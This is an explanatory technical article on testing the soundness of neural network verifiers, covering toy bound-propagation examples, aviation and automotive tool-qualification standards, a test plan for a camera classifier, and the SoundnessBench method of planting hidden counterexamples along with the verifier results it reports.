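# Validating neural network verifiers with ground-truth test suites and competition results

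## What a neural network verifier claims and how its verdict can be wrong

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute that a neural network has a stated property for every input in a given region. The property might be that an image classifier keeps its label when each pixel changes a little, or that a collision-avoidance network for aircraft never gives a certain advisory in a certain range of situations. Ordinary testing cannot prove such a property, because even a small region contains far more inputs than anyone could test. A verifier analyzes the whole region at once, so a verdict that the property holds is a mathematical claim about every input in the region, including those nobody has tested.

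Research groups build most of these programs, and since 2020 they have compared them every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen verifiers and 3,618 test problems, on networks with about a hundred to 138 million parameters. Outside research, if a verifier could show that a network in an aircraft meets a safety requirement, its verdict could replace other evidence in certification. That works only if the verdict is right, and verifiers have bugs like other software.

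### The question and its four answers

A network is a function f that takes a list of numbers x and returns another list. A classifier returns one score per class, and the highest score decides the label. The input region C is usually a box containing every input whose coordinates all lie within a perturbation radius ε of some known example. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write the verification problem as the condition that h(x) > 0 for all x in C. For robustness, h is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the correct class scores 2.0 and the other two score 1.4 and −0.3, the margin is 0.6. An input in C whose margin is zero or less is a counterexample. An instance consists of the network, the property and the region, usually with a time limit.

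A network with a single input s and two neurons is enough to show how verifiers work and how they fail:

y = ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s) + 0.1, with s in [−1, 1] and the property y > 0.

ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. The output y represents the margin.

A verifier can return four answers on such an instance. UNSAT means that no counterexample exists, so the property holds. SAT means that a counterexample exists, and the verifier is expected to produce it. The names come from logic solvers, which report whether some input can satisfy a formula. In VNN-COMP, as Ladner and colleagues explain, the formula describes a counterexample rather than the desired behaviour. The other two answers are inconclusive. "Unknown" means that the verifier stopped without reaching a verdict, and "timeout" means that it was still running when the time limit ran out.

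### Searching for a counterexample, then proving there is none

Most verifiers begin with an adversarial attack, a quick search for an input that breaks the property. A common choice is projected gradient descent, which picks a starting point, computes the direction in which the margin falls, steps that way, moves back to the edge of the region if the step has left it, and repeats. On the toy network, y rises with slope 1 from s = −1 to s = 0 and stays at 1.1 from there on. An attack that starts at s = −0.5 moves left until it reaches the edge at s = −1, where y = 0.1. An attack that starts at s = 0.5 never moves, because the slope there is zero. Neither attack finds a counterexample, but that doesn't prove none exists, because each has checked only a handful of points.

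Some verifiers search for a counterexample before attempting a proof, to save computation. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in VNN-COMP 2026, runs an attack, then tries a proof, and returns "unknown" if both fail. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, also searches first. Agate, another 2026 entry, runs the attack and the proof in parallel.

The proof usually rests on bound propagation: the verifier starts from the range of the input and works out, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value. In the simplest version, interval arithmetic, each range is just a lowest and a highest number. For s in [−1, 1], s + 1 lies in [0, 2], so ReLU(s + 1) lies in [0, 2] as well. ReLU(s) lies in [0, 1]. The smallest possible difference is 0 − 1 and the largest 2 − 0, and adding 0.1 gives

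y in [−0.9, 2.1].

This range is correct in that it contains every true output. If its lower end were above zero, the property would be proved, since no output in the range could violate it. But the lower end is −0.9, so the verifier can conclude nothing. The network never outputs −0.9. Interval arithmetic gets this value by combining ReLU(s + 1) = 0, which requires s = −1, with ReLU(s) = 1, which requires s = 1. It treats the two neurons as independent, even though both depend on the same s.

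Better methods keep track of that connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines in place of fixed numbers. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the usual construction. Where a ReLU's input can be negative or positive, the upper line joins the two ends of the curve, and the lower line runs through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 that the verifier can tune. Here the upper line for ReLU(s) is (s + 1)/2. Since s + 1 is never negative in this region, ReLU(s + 1) equals s + 1, and so

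y ≥ (s + 1) − (s + 1)/2 + 0.1 = (s + 1)/2 + 0.1 ≥ 0.1.

A final bound above zero proves the property. But on a network with thousands of neurons, the gaps between the lines and the true curves add up, and the bound often drops below zero even when the property holds.

Branch and bound remedies this by splitting the problem into cases, bounding each case separately, and splitting again any that remain undecided. The verifier typically splits on an unstable neuron, one whose input range includes both signs, because fixing the sign turns the ReLU into a linear function. In the toy network ReLU(s) is unstable, and splitting on it cuts the region at s = 0. For s ≤ 0, ReLU(s) is zero and s + 1 lies in [0, 1], so even crude interval arithmetic gives y in [0.1, 1.1]. For s ≥ 0, s + 1 lies in [1, 2] and ReLU(s) in [0, 1], which gives y in [0.1, 2.1]. Both lower bounds are positive and the two cases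 cover the whole region, so the verifier can return UNSAT. The lower bound of 0.1 is also exact, because y equals 0.1 at s = −1.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never returns a false UNSAT, meaning it never reports that a property holds when a counterexample exists. It is complete if it always reaches a definite verdict, given enough time. The two properties are independent. For example, a program that returned "unknown" for every instance would be sound, but incomplete and of no use. SuperSimple is incomplete by design because it never splits. The team behind PyRAT, a French verifier, described it as both sound and complete for ReLU networks in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Completeness can require a lot of computation. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with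 every unstable neuron, so thirty of them can mean more than a billion cases. This is why "unknown" and "timeout" are common answers and don't indicate a fault.

Now change the constant in the toy network from 0.1 to −0.05. At s = −1 the output is 0 − 0 − 0.05 = −0.05, so s = −1 is a counterexample, as is every s up to −0.95. Together they fill 2.5% of the region. Suppose that a verifier has a bug, perhaps a slip in how it rescales inputs, and examines [−0.9, 0.9] where it should examine [−1, 1]. Everything after that is done correctly. With interval arithmetic and one split at s = 0, a correct verifier and the faulty one compute these bounds on y:

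| Verifier | Region examined | Bounds for s ≤ 0 | Bounds for s ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | [−1, 1] | [−0.05, 0.95] | [−0.05, 1.95] |
| Faulty | [−0.9, 0.9] | [0.05, 0.95] | [0.05, 1.85] |

The correct verifier cannot finish yet. One more split, at s = 0.5, verifies the right half, but no amount of splitting will verify the left, and running the network at s = −1 finds the counterexample. The faulty verifier computes two positive lower bounds and returns UNSAT. Its arithmetic is correct, but its proof covers the wrong region.

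On the original network, with the constant 0.1, the same fault makes the verifier compute a minimum of 0.2 instead of the true 0.1, but its verdict of UNSAT is still correct. A test suite made only of properties that hold would never expose the fault.

The attack can also hide the fault. If the attack code uses the correct region and starts anywhere left of zero, it reaches s = −1, the verifier returns SAT, and the broken proof code never runs. If the attack starts right of zero, it gets stuck on the flat part, and the proof code then runs and returns the false UNSAT. So the same program can be right or wrong on the same instance, depending on the attack's random starting point. Because of this difficulty, Zhou and colleagues designed their test problems to have counterexamples that attacks tend to miss.

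Some verifiers use methods that are known to risk a false UNSAT. SobolBox, an entry in both the 2025 and 2026 competitions, samples the input region, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and returns UNSAT if the resulting range contains no violation. A range built from samples can only be too small, so it can miss a violation. The reasoning that makes bound propagation safe doesn't apply here, because it requires a range that contains every possible output. SobolBox's developer accurately calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". NNV also includes an optional method with only probabilistic guarantees. Anyone using an UNSAT as evidence therefore has to know which method produced it, as well as which program.

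### Why a false UNSAT is the dangerous error

A verifier can also make the opposite error and return a false SAT, reporting that a property is violated when it holds. This wastes an engineer's time but is easy to catch, because a SAT verdict comes with an input that anyone can run. If a verifier reports s = −1 as a counterexample for the original toy network, one evaluation gives y = 0.1, which shows that the counterexample is invalid. In 2026, Agate lost points in the competition because a last-minute bug made it output invalid counterexamples, an error that anyone could have detected by replaying them.

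An UNSAT verdict usually comes with nothing a user can replay to check it. Kind 2 is a program that checks designs of software systems, and its *Proof Certificates* describes the same problem in that field, where most tools return no supporting evidence when they declare a property satisfied. In certification, a false UNSAT enters the safety file as proof that a hazard is absent, and the people who rely on it have less reason to look for the hazard by other means.

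A verifier can guard against wrong verdicts by producing a proof that a much simpler program can check. Marabou, a long-established verifier, can do this. The verdict then depends on the checker, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and computes with rounded numbers. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement that avoids the resulting numerical instability and has a formally verified core. Proof checking is promising, but it works only for verifiers that produce proofs, and Zhou and colleagues note that it cannot test most other, independently developed verifiers.

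People disagree about how much harm such bugs do. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) finds a strong case for treating verification tools as critical software, since one defect can undermine every guarantee they give, but a footnote expresses doubt about how dangerous the bugs are. That doubt is reasonable when a verifier is one check among several, but much less so when its verdict is meant to replace another check, as with certification credit.

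### Where errors enter, and what tool qualification asks

A verifier can have faults other than a shrunken region. The formula that bounds an operator may be wrong. For example, it may cap ReLU(s) at 0.5 when it can reach 1. The splitting code may lose a case. If it drops the half where s ≤ 0, the network with the constant −0.05 outputs 0.95 everywhere in the half that remains. Many verifiers use an external solver for the parts of the problem that are linear or integer programs, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that such solvers may use heuristics that break soundness. The verifier may also misread the property. Before 2026, the competition's specification language had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser, and these accepted slightly different input. Finally, rounding can push a bound that should be just below zero to just above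 it.

Safety standards use tool qualification to establish that a project can rely on a tool's output without checking it again. In civil aviation, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies the result, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020). A neural network verifier would count as a tool that cannot put an error into the aircraft's software but could fail to detect one. DO-333, the aviation supplement on formal methods, requires evidence of soundness only for the underlying method. Cofer's *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (2015) says that this evidence is typically peer-reviewed papers and that the soundness of the tool itself was left to qualification. The toy fault shows how a tool can be unsound even though its method is sound. A paper can prove that branch and bound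 never misses a counterexample in the region it searches, and the theorem remains true when the program searches the wrong region, [−0.9, 0.9]. Proving the program correct line by line would rule out such faults, but a mature verifier is a large library that runs on several platforms, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) judges that direct verification would be close to infeasible. For most verifiers, that leaves testing on instances whose correct verdict is already known.

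## Setting the requirements for a validation test suite

What the verifier must do has to be written down before anyone builds test instances, because otherwise the tests have no pass or fail criterion. Safety standards already govern this step for other software tools, such as code generators and code checkers. They do not mention neural network verifiers, but most of their rules apply directly.

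### What the tool standards require

In civil aviation, DO-330 (ED-215 in Europe) sets out how to qualify a tool. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, determines how strict the qualification must be, from tool qualification level 1 (TQL-1), the strictest, to TQL-5. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that for tools that can miss errors but not introduce them, the level depends on how much other work the project skips because of the tool. If a verifier proves a trained classifier robust and the project uses the proof only as evidence about that classifier, the verifier would need TQL-5. If the project also uses the proof to skip some tests of the code that runs the classifier on board, which the verifier did not check, it would need TQL-4 for software at the two most critical levels, A and B.

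The difference between TQL-5 and TQL-4 matters for research software because a user can qualify a tool at TQL-5 without any data from its developer. TQL-4 also requires a description of every function in the tool, tests against that description, and some detail about the tool's architecture.

At either level, the user writes the Tool Operational Requirements, which state what the project needs from the tool. The user then installs the tool in its operational environment, meaning the machines, libraries and settings of the actual project, and carries out four checks. DO-330 lists them as objectives 4 to 7 of its Table T-0, and a users' group of the standards bodies has clarified each one:

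- **Objective 4:** the requirements are complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent. The detailed text of DO-330 omits "verifiable", but the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1044 Clarification of Objective 4 from DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0* (2020) concludes that it still applies.
- **Objective 5:** the installed tool complies with the requirements. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1041 Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024) adds that at TQL-1 and TQL-2 the tool's developers should not write these test cases.
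- **Objective 6:** the requirements cover the whole process that the tool will eliminate, reduce or automate. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1003 Tool Operational Requirements Validation* (2018), the user checks this by review and analysis.
- **Objective 7:** the installed tool meets the project's needs when it runs. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1004 Clarification of developer-TOR* (2018) describes how the user's own representative use cases supply the tests.

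Objectives 5 and 7 both involve running the tool, but a verifier can meet one without meeting the other. Suppose a classifier takes pixel values between 0 and 1 and divides them by 0.25 before its first layer, and the verifier's requirements define ε in these rescaled units. A pixel change of 2/255, about 0.0078, then becomes about 0.031. If a project script passes 0.0078 to the verifier without rescaling it, the verifier meets its requirements but proves robustness for only a quarter of the intended change. Only a test that starts from the project's own images and scripts would reveal this error.

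Even at TQL-5, the user must also analyze how the tool's known problems affect the requirements, as Pothon notes. For an open-source verifier, that means reading its public bug reports and adding a test for each relevant one. The user must explain how the tool's determinism is ensured, which the Forum for Aeronautical Software includes in the minimum information for a TQL-5 tool. A verifier whose attack starts from random points therefore needs a fixed seed.

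Formal methods tools can go through this process, at least in principle. NASA has published material from simulated DO-330 qualifications of the model checker Java PathFinder and the static analysis engine CodeHawk. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) also examined whether a project could qualify a proof checker instead of the model checker that produces the proofs. The test suite would then have to target the proof checker.

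Carmakers work under ISO 26262, which covers software tools in clause 11 of Part 8. In the 2011 edition, as mapped by Wildmoser, the project first evaluates the tool (11.4.5) and then qualifies it if necessary (11.4.6). According to Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification*, the evaluation combines the possible effect of a tool error with the chance that someone would notice it. If nobody checks the verdict by other means, a false UNSAT can have a serious effect and is unlikely to be noticed.

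Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* lists validation by testing as one of the permitted ways to qualify a tool, alongside evidence from past use and an assessment of the tool's development. Subclause 11.4.9 requires the tests to demonstrate that the tool meets its specified requirements. The project must analyze every malfunction that occurs during validation, its possible consequences, and the ways to avoid or detect it. It must also examine how the tool reacts to anomalous operating conditions, such as incomplete input data or a forbidden combination of settings.

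IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, and clause 7.4.4 of its Part 3 covers support tools. In the 2010 edition, a verifier belongs to class T2, for tools that can miss a defect but cannot create one. A project that uses a T2 tool must have documentation that defines the tool's behaviour, and must assess how much it relies on the tool and how the tool could fail. Only T3 tools, which include code generators and compilers, need evidence that they conform to their documentation. Still, the standard's list of what a validation record must contain (7.4.4.7) suits a verifier well. It includes the functions tested, the test cases, their results, and every discrepancy between expected and actual results.

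These standards' minimum requirements differ most on bad input. DO-330 includes robustness tests, which check that the tool responds to failure conditions in a defined way and does not produce wrong output, but Pothon lists them among the developer's objectives, which TQL-5 omits. A project could therefore qualify a verifier at TQL-5 without ever testing it on a broken file. Since such tests take little effort and a wrong UNSAT could have serious consequences, a validation suite in any industry should follow ISO 26262 on this point.

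### Guidance specific to neural networks in late 2026

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, addresses formal methods for neural networks in Issue 02 of its AI concept paper (March 2024), which sets objectives for applicants and suggests ways to meet them. Under objective LM-13, on robustness in adverse conditions, EASA calls formal methods promising but limited to local evaluations at the current state of research. A robustness proof around one image is an example of a local evaluation. Objective IMP-06 covers converting a trained network into the version that runs on board. EASA expects applicants to need specific methods, such as formal ones, to show that the conversion preserved the network's properties. Neither objective sets a test for the program that produces the proof.

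ForMuLA (2023), EASA's joint project with the aerospace company Collins Aerospace, also does not endorse particular tools. According to EASA, the project demonstrated that formal methods can support evidence of stability, robustness and intended behaviour. It used a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings, which maintenance staff on the ground would use. The project also found that the tools need to scale better.

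Cofer (2023) describes related work that used Marabou to analyze a collision-avoidance network. The analysis showed that, at the minimum distance, the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder, which was unintended. Anyone can replay a finding like this, so Marabou needs to be qualified only when the project relies on it having found nothing.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) proposes that an AI-based tool should need qualification when a safety-related activity relies on its unverified output, which is much the same rule that civil aviation already applies to other software tools. The level of qualification should match the risk. A verifier is not normally an AI-based tool, but the same reasoning applies to it.

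EASA is still preparing the detailed rules. It published a first proposal for rules on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second would follow in 2026. EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026, with comments due by August 12. EASA (2026) describes its additions as mainly reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation.

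The industry standard on machine learning in aircraft, SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324, was also unfinished in mid-2026. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of June workshop slides, gives the standard's planned publication date as the end of 2026. The slides also list a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Until these documents take effect, a team that wants credit for a verifier's proof has to start from the general tool standards and agree on the details with its regulator.

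### From the standards to requirements for a verifier

Consider a camera system that sorts 32 × 32 greyscale images into five classes, using a small convolutional network. The project wants proofs that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel alters the label. Its requirements should begin with a declared range, which states the conditions under which the project will rely on the verifier:

| Item | Declared range |
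|---|---|
| Operators | Convolution, ReLU, average pooling, flattening, fully connected layers |
| Operator parameters | Convolution: 3 × 3 kernel, stride 1 or 2, padding 0 or 1. Pooling: 2 × 2 window, stride 2, padding 0 or 1, padded zeros left out of the average |
| Network size | Up to six layers and 10,000 ReLU neurons |
| Property | The correct class scores higher than each of the other four, for every input in a box with ε up to 2/255 |
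| Precision | 32-bit floating-point numbers in the network and the verifier |
| Options and environment | One verifier version and settings file, splitting on, probabilistic methods off, fixed seed, named processor and library versions |

Operator parameters need their own row because a verifier can support an operator and still mishandle one of its settings. Average pooling, which replaces each small window of values with their mean, is linear, so a verifier can bound it without approximation. A verifier can still get it wrong when padding surrounds the image with zeros, because the mean depends on whether those zeros are counted. PyTorch, a widely used library for building networks, counts them by default, while ONNX, the file format in which VNN-COMP distributes its networks, leaves them out by default. A verifier that loads an ONNX file into PyTorch without carrying the setting over analyzes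 a different network from the one in the file.

At the corner of a padded image, a 2 × 2 window contains one real value and three zeros. Suppose that the real value p can lie anywhere in [0.6, 0.8] and that the margin is 0.5 minus the pooled value:

- Zeros left out (correct): the pooled value is p, so the margin lies in [−0.3, −0.1] and every input is a counterexample.
- Zeros counted (wrong): the pooled value is p/4, so the margin lies in [0.3, 0.35] and the verifier returns a false UNSAT.

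A test would miss this fault if it used no padding or if the decisive pixels were in the middle of the image. The requirement therefore has to specify the padding setting, and the result of at least one test has to depend on it.

Each test should carry the identifier of the requirement it checks. These links show which requirements have no tests, which is hard to see in a suite assembled from whatever benchmarks were at hand. They also show which tests need new variants when the project changes, for example if the next version of the classifier uses a 3 × 3 pooling window. The user should also repeat the tests after updating a library that the verifier uses. EASA's objective IMP-07 similarly requires applicants to assess differences between the platforms used for training and for verifying the on-board network, including differences in mathematical libraries.

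The expected verdict for each test instance must come from a source other than the verifier under test. If the tester records the verifier's current output as the correct answer, the test will detect only later changes to that output, and existing errors will pass. The tester can instead construct the instance so that its answer is known, or derive the answer independently.

DO-330 requires separate authors for the operational tests only at TQL-1 and TQL-2, but a verifier's suite needs independence at every level. A developer who mistakenly believes that padded zeros count will make the same mistake when writing the expected verdict. The suite's software must also be independent. If the replay script loads the network through the verifier's own code, it repeats the padding error and may accept an invalid counterexample. Pothon describes similar precautions for a tool that checks another tool's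 output: separate teams, different techniques, and attention to shared libraries.

The programs that generate the instances and replay the counterexamples can also have bugs. The Forum for Aeronautical Software holds that, at TQL-1 to TQL-4, tools used to develop or verify a tool also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. A project that seeks TQL-4 for its verifier should therefore keep these programs small or check their results separately.

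### Malformed and unsupported input

For input outside the declared range, a verifier should return an explicit error that identifies the problem. A definite verdict is a guess, even if it happens to be right. Crashing without a message, writing an empty result file and silently skipping a layer are also failures. Returning only "unknown" is safer than guessing, but it misleads the engineer, who may allow more time when the problem is the file.

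Malformed input includes a truncated network file, a weight that is not a number, a property that refers to a sixth class when the network has five, and a region with no limits for one pixel. A region can also have reversed limits. If a script swaps them, a pixel might have to be at least 0.7 and at most 0.3. No input satisfies that, so no counterexample exists and UNSAT is logically correct. But the engineer would receive a proof about an empty set of images and might record it as evidence of robustness. The requirements should therefore specify that the verifier reports an error when a region is empty.

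Unsupported input is well formed but uses a feature the verifier cannot handle, such as a pooling option it does not implement. The tester should start from a network that the verifier handles correctly and add one unsupported feature per test. If several appear together, the verifier may reject the file because of one and silently ignore the others.

Sometimes a verifier correctly handles an operator that the project never declared or tested. For example, it might support max pooling when the table above lists only average pooling. The developer has no reason to make the verifier reject such networks, so the project needs a small program that checks each file against the declared range before the verifier runs. That program becomes part of the installed tool, and the suite should test it too.

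### Failure modes and pass rules

The following plan for the camera classifier is based on the requirements and the likely faults. "Valid SAT" means that independent software has replayed the counterexample and confirmed that it lies in the region and breaks the property.

| Failure mode | Kind of instance | Expected verdict | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling counts padded zeros | Violated only through pixels at the image border | SAT | Valid SAT passes; UNSAT fails |
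| Region too small, for example through wrong units | Violated only near the edge of the region | SAT | Valid SAT passes; UNSAT fails |
| Bound on a ReLU too tight | Violated, with a counterexample that attacks tend to miss; attack switched off | SAT | Valid SAT passes; "unknown" is undecided; UNSAT fails |
| Splitting loses a case | Violated only where one chosen ReLU outputs zero; attack switched off | SAT | Valid SAT passes; "unknown" is undecided; UNSAT fails |
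| Property misread: all four rivals must win, not any one | Violated by exactly one rival class | SAT | Valid SAT passes; UNSAT fails |
| Rounding lifts a bound above zero | Violated by a very small amount | SAT | SAT passes if the replay confirms it within a stated tolerance; UNSAT fails |
| Unfinished search reported as proof | Violated and hard, with a very short time limit | SAT | Timeout or valid SAT passes; UNSAT fails |
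| Invalid counterexample | Property holds with a clear margin | UNSAT | UNSAT passes; SAT fails |
| Bounds too loose to be useful | Property holds, on a network of the project's size | UNSAT | UNSAT within the required time passes; "unknown" fails the performance requirement |
| Unsupported pooling option ignored | Valid network with one undeclared option | None: error | Explicit error passes; any verdict fails |
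| Empty region accepted | Lower limit above upper limit for one pixel | None: error | Explicit error passes; any verdict fails |

Most of these rows use violated instances because only they can expose a false UNSAT. The suite also needs instances whose property holds. Otherwise, a program that always answered "unknown" on well-formed networks would never fail outright.

Two rows require the attack to be off so that the proof code is sure to run. But the project will normally run the verifier with the attack on, so validation has to cover that setting too. The tester should therefore run violated instances both ways and record the results separately.

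A single false UNSAT within the declared range fails the verifier, however many other verdicts are correct, because the requirement is that none occur. The project can have the fault repaired and run the whole suite again, or narrow the declared range. If the verifier fails only on padded pooling, the project could declare pooling with padding 0 only and reject networks with padded pooling before they reach the verifier. ISO 26262 allows this kind of remedy when it calls for measures to avoid a malfunction. The project should first understand the cause, though, because a fault in how the verifier reads operator settings could also affect convolution.

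### How to score a timeout

If a verifier times out on a violated instance, the tester should record the result as undecided and leave it out of the count of correct verdicts. The timeout isn't a soundness failure, because the verifier returned no false verdict, but counting it as a pass would give credit for slowness.

Suppose a suite has 200 violated instances, and a verifier returns 150 valid SATs, 50 timeouts and no UNSAT. "No false UNSAT in 200 tests" would be true but would overstate the evidence. If the 50 timeouts were the only instances with padded pooling, the verifier would have returned no correct verdict on that setting. The report should give the number of decided and undecided instances for each requirement, and the plan should set a minimum number of decided instances for each one before testing begins. If a requirement falls short of its minimum, the tester can allow more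 time or build a smaller network with the same feature.

On a violated instance, an "unknown" can be more informative than a timeout. An incomplete verifier that bounds the entire input region and then returns "unknown" has finished running its bounding code and correctly failed to prove the property. A verifier that times out during branch and bound may have stopped before reaching the subproblem that contains the counterexample, so a fault in how it handles that subproblem could go undetected.

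A timeout counts as a failure when the requirements set a time limit. If the project needs a verdict within ten minutes on networks of the declared size, a verifier that times out at ten minutes fails the performance requirement, but the timeout doesn't show whether the verifier is sound. The tester should measure speed on the project's own hardware under its usual load, because the same instance can finish on an idle machine and time out on a busy one. It can be harmless for repeated runs of an instance to vary between UNSAT and timeout, but if they vary between UNSAT and SAT, at least one verdict is wrong.

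## Building test cases with planted counterexamples

Most rows in the plan for the camera classifier call for violated instances, which are easy to produce. A tester can take an ordinary trained network, choose a large ε, and use projected gradient descent to find an input that changes the label. But the verifier's own opening attack will probably find a similar input within seconds, and then, as in the toy example, the proof code never runs. A verifier with broken proof code could therefore get every verdict right on a suite of such instances.

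A tester can avoid this while leaving the attack on by planting a counterexample that attacks cannot find. When the attack fails, the verifier moves on to its proof code, and the tester still knows the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench on this idea, partly because no competitor in VNN-COMP 2023 could refute Marabou's claim to have proved a whole set of vision transformer instances. They published a first version in December 2024 and the final one in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* a year later.

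### Placing the counterexample

The inputs in SoundnessBench are random numbers, so the networks have no practical use. Each input has 10, 25 or 75 values, where 25 values form a 5 × 5 image with one channel and 75 form a 5 × 5 image with three. ε is 0.2 or 0.5. Each network comes with 20 inputs and their correct labels. Ten of these inputs have a planted counterexample, and the other ten, called regular instances, do not.

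To place a counterexample near an input x₀, the generator moves every coordinate up or down by a random amount between 0.98ε and ε. With ε = 0.2, each value changes by between 0.196 and 0.2. The resulting point, x_c, lies almost at a corner of the box. The generator also draws a wrong label t for x_c. Zhou and colleagues chose this distance to keep x_c well away from x₀, because the network must give the two points different labels. The position also helps test verifiers, since one that examines a box more than 2% too small leaves x_c out.

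Random sampling will almost never land so close to x_c. The block from which the generator draws the point covers 1% of each coordinate's range, so with 25 inputs it fills only 10⁻⁵⁰ of the box. An attack can do better only if the slope of the margin leads it to that block, which the training has to prevent.

### Training the network to hide it

An untrained network has no reason to misclassify x_c, so Zhou and colleagues train each network with a loss, a number that training tries to reduce, made of two parts:

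L = L_CEX + L_adv

The first part makes the planted points into real counterexamples. With f_y for the score of the correct class, f_t for the score of the wrong label and n = 10 planted points, it is

L_CEX = (1/n) Σ max(0, f_y(x_c) − f_t(x_c) + λ), with λ = 0.01.

The published formula writes the two scores at differently labelled points, but a counterexample is defined by both scores at x_c. Suppose that at x_c the correct class scores 1.000 and the wrong one 0.995. The term is then 0.015, and training can reduce it by raising the wrong score. Once the wrong class leads by 0.01, the term is zero and no longer affects training.

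That cap matters because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, never reaches zero. With two classes, the loss falls from about 0.69 when the wrong class leads by 0.01 to 0.007 when the lead is 5, so training would keep widening the lead. Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead makes the counterexample easier for attacks to find.

The second part is adversarial training, which teaches the network to resist attacks everywhere else. In each epoch, or pass through the data, projected gradient descent searches the box around every input for the perturbation δ that does the most damage, using up to 150 starting points and 150 steps. The training keeps the perturbations from the last 300 epochs in a list W for each input, and penalizes errors on all of them:

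L_adv = (1/2n) Σ (1/|W|) Σ CE(f(x₀ + δ), y)

The outer sum runs over all 20 inputs, the inner one over the perturbations in W, and CE is cross-entropy.

Ordinary adversarial training uses only the newest perturbation, i.e. a window of size 1. It fails here because the two parts of the loss conflict. One pushes the network to be wrong at x_c and the other pushes it to be right all around x_c, and correcting the latest perturbation often undoes an earlier correction. Keeping the old perturbations in the loss prevents this. Networks trained this way would probably do badly on new data, but that doesn't matter for testing soundness.

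To measure how much each technique contributes, Zhou and colleagues trained a network with one convolutional layer five times in each setting. The table gives the average number of counterexamples, out of ten, that stayed hidden:

| Setting | No margin cap, window 300 | Cap, window 1 | Cap, window 10 | Cap, window 100 | Cap, window 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.2, 25 inputs | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
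| ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ε = 0.5, 25 inputs | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| ε = 0.5, 75 inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.6 | 5.8 |

Both techniques are necessary, although a window of 300 is not always better than one of 100. The outcome also depends on luck. Five training runs of one average-pooling network produced 9, 10, 9, 9 and 4 hidden counterexamples, so users should plan to train a network more than once.

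### Filtering, and mixing in regular instances

After training, Zhou and colleagues check that the network classifies x₀ correctly and x_c wrongly. They then attack the box much harder than during training, using 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, and also run AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. They discard the instance if any attack finds a counterexample, planted or not.

They did this for 26 networks of nine designs: fully connected networks, convolutional networks (some with average pooling, or with the smooth activation functions tanh and sigmoid in place of ReLU) and vision transformers. All 260 planted points became counterexamples, and 206 of them stayed hidden. In 22 networks, at least seven stayed hidden. The fewest stayed hidden in two average-pooling networks with ε = 0.2 (none in one, one in the other) and a sigmoid network (one).

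The 260 regular instances make the answers harder to guess. If every instance were violated, a developer could pass the test by making the verifier never return UNSAT. But nobody has established the correct verdicts for the regular instances. Attacks found no counterexamples in them, but that doesn't prove that none exist, so a tester cannot mark an UNSAT on these instances as right or wrong.

### What the verifiers answered

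Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. They ran α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, and George Mason University's NeuralSAT with both activation splitting, which divides the problem by the behaviour of individual neurons, and input splitting, which divides the input box. They ran PyRAT in its default mode and Marabou in its 2023 and 2024 competition versions.

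The paper reports percentages, which can mislead when a network has few hidden counterexamples. In one average-pooling network, "100%" false UNSAT for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT means one instance out of one. Combining the percentages with the number of hidden counterexamples in each network gives these counts:

| Verifier | Planted instances it supports | False UNSAT | SAT (correct) | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
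| α,β-CROWN, activation splitting | 206 | 10 | 10 | 186 |
| α,β-CROWN, input splitting | 206 | 7 | 7 | 192 |
| NeuralSAT, activation splitting | 206 | 10 | 6 | 190 |
| NeuralSAT, input splitting | 206 | 4 | 10 | 192 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 | 0 | 186 |
| Marabou 2023 | 206 | 29 | 3 | 174 |
| Marabou 2024 | 186 | 0 | 3 | 183 |

Three of the four verifiers therefore returned false UNSAT verdicts in at least one version. PyRAT and Marabou 2024 returned none, but this is weak evidence of soundness, and neither supports the 20 vision transformer instances. PyRAT proved 34 of the 240 regular instances it supports, so it can return UNSAT, but it did not decide any planted instance. The evidence for α,β-CROWN is also weak on instances without average pooling, where activation splitting reached a verdict on only 3 of 186. Under the scoring rule for timeouts, a project could count only those three as passes.

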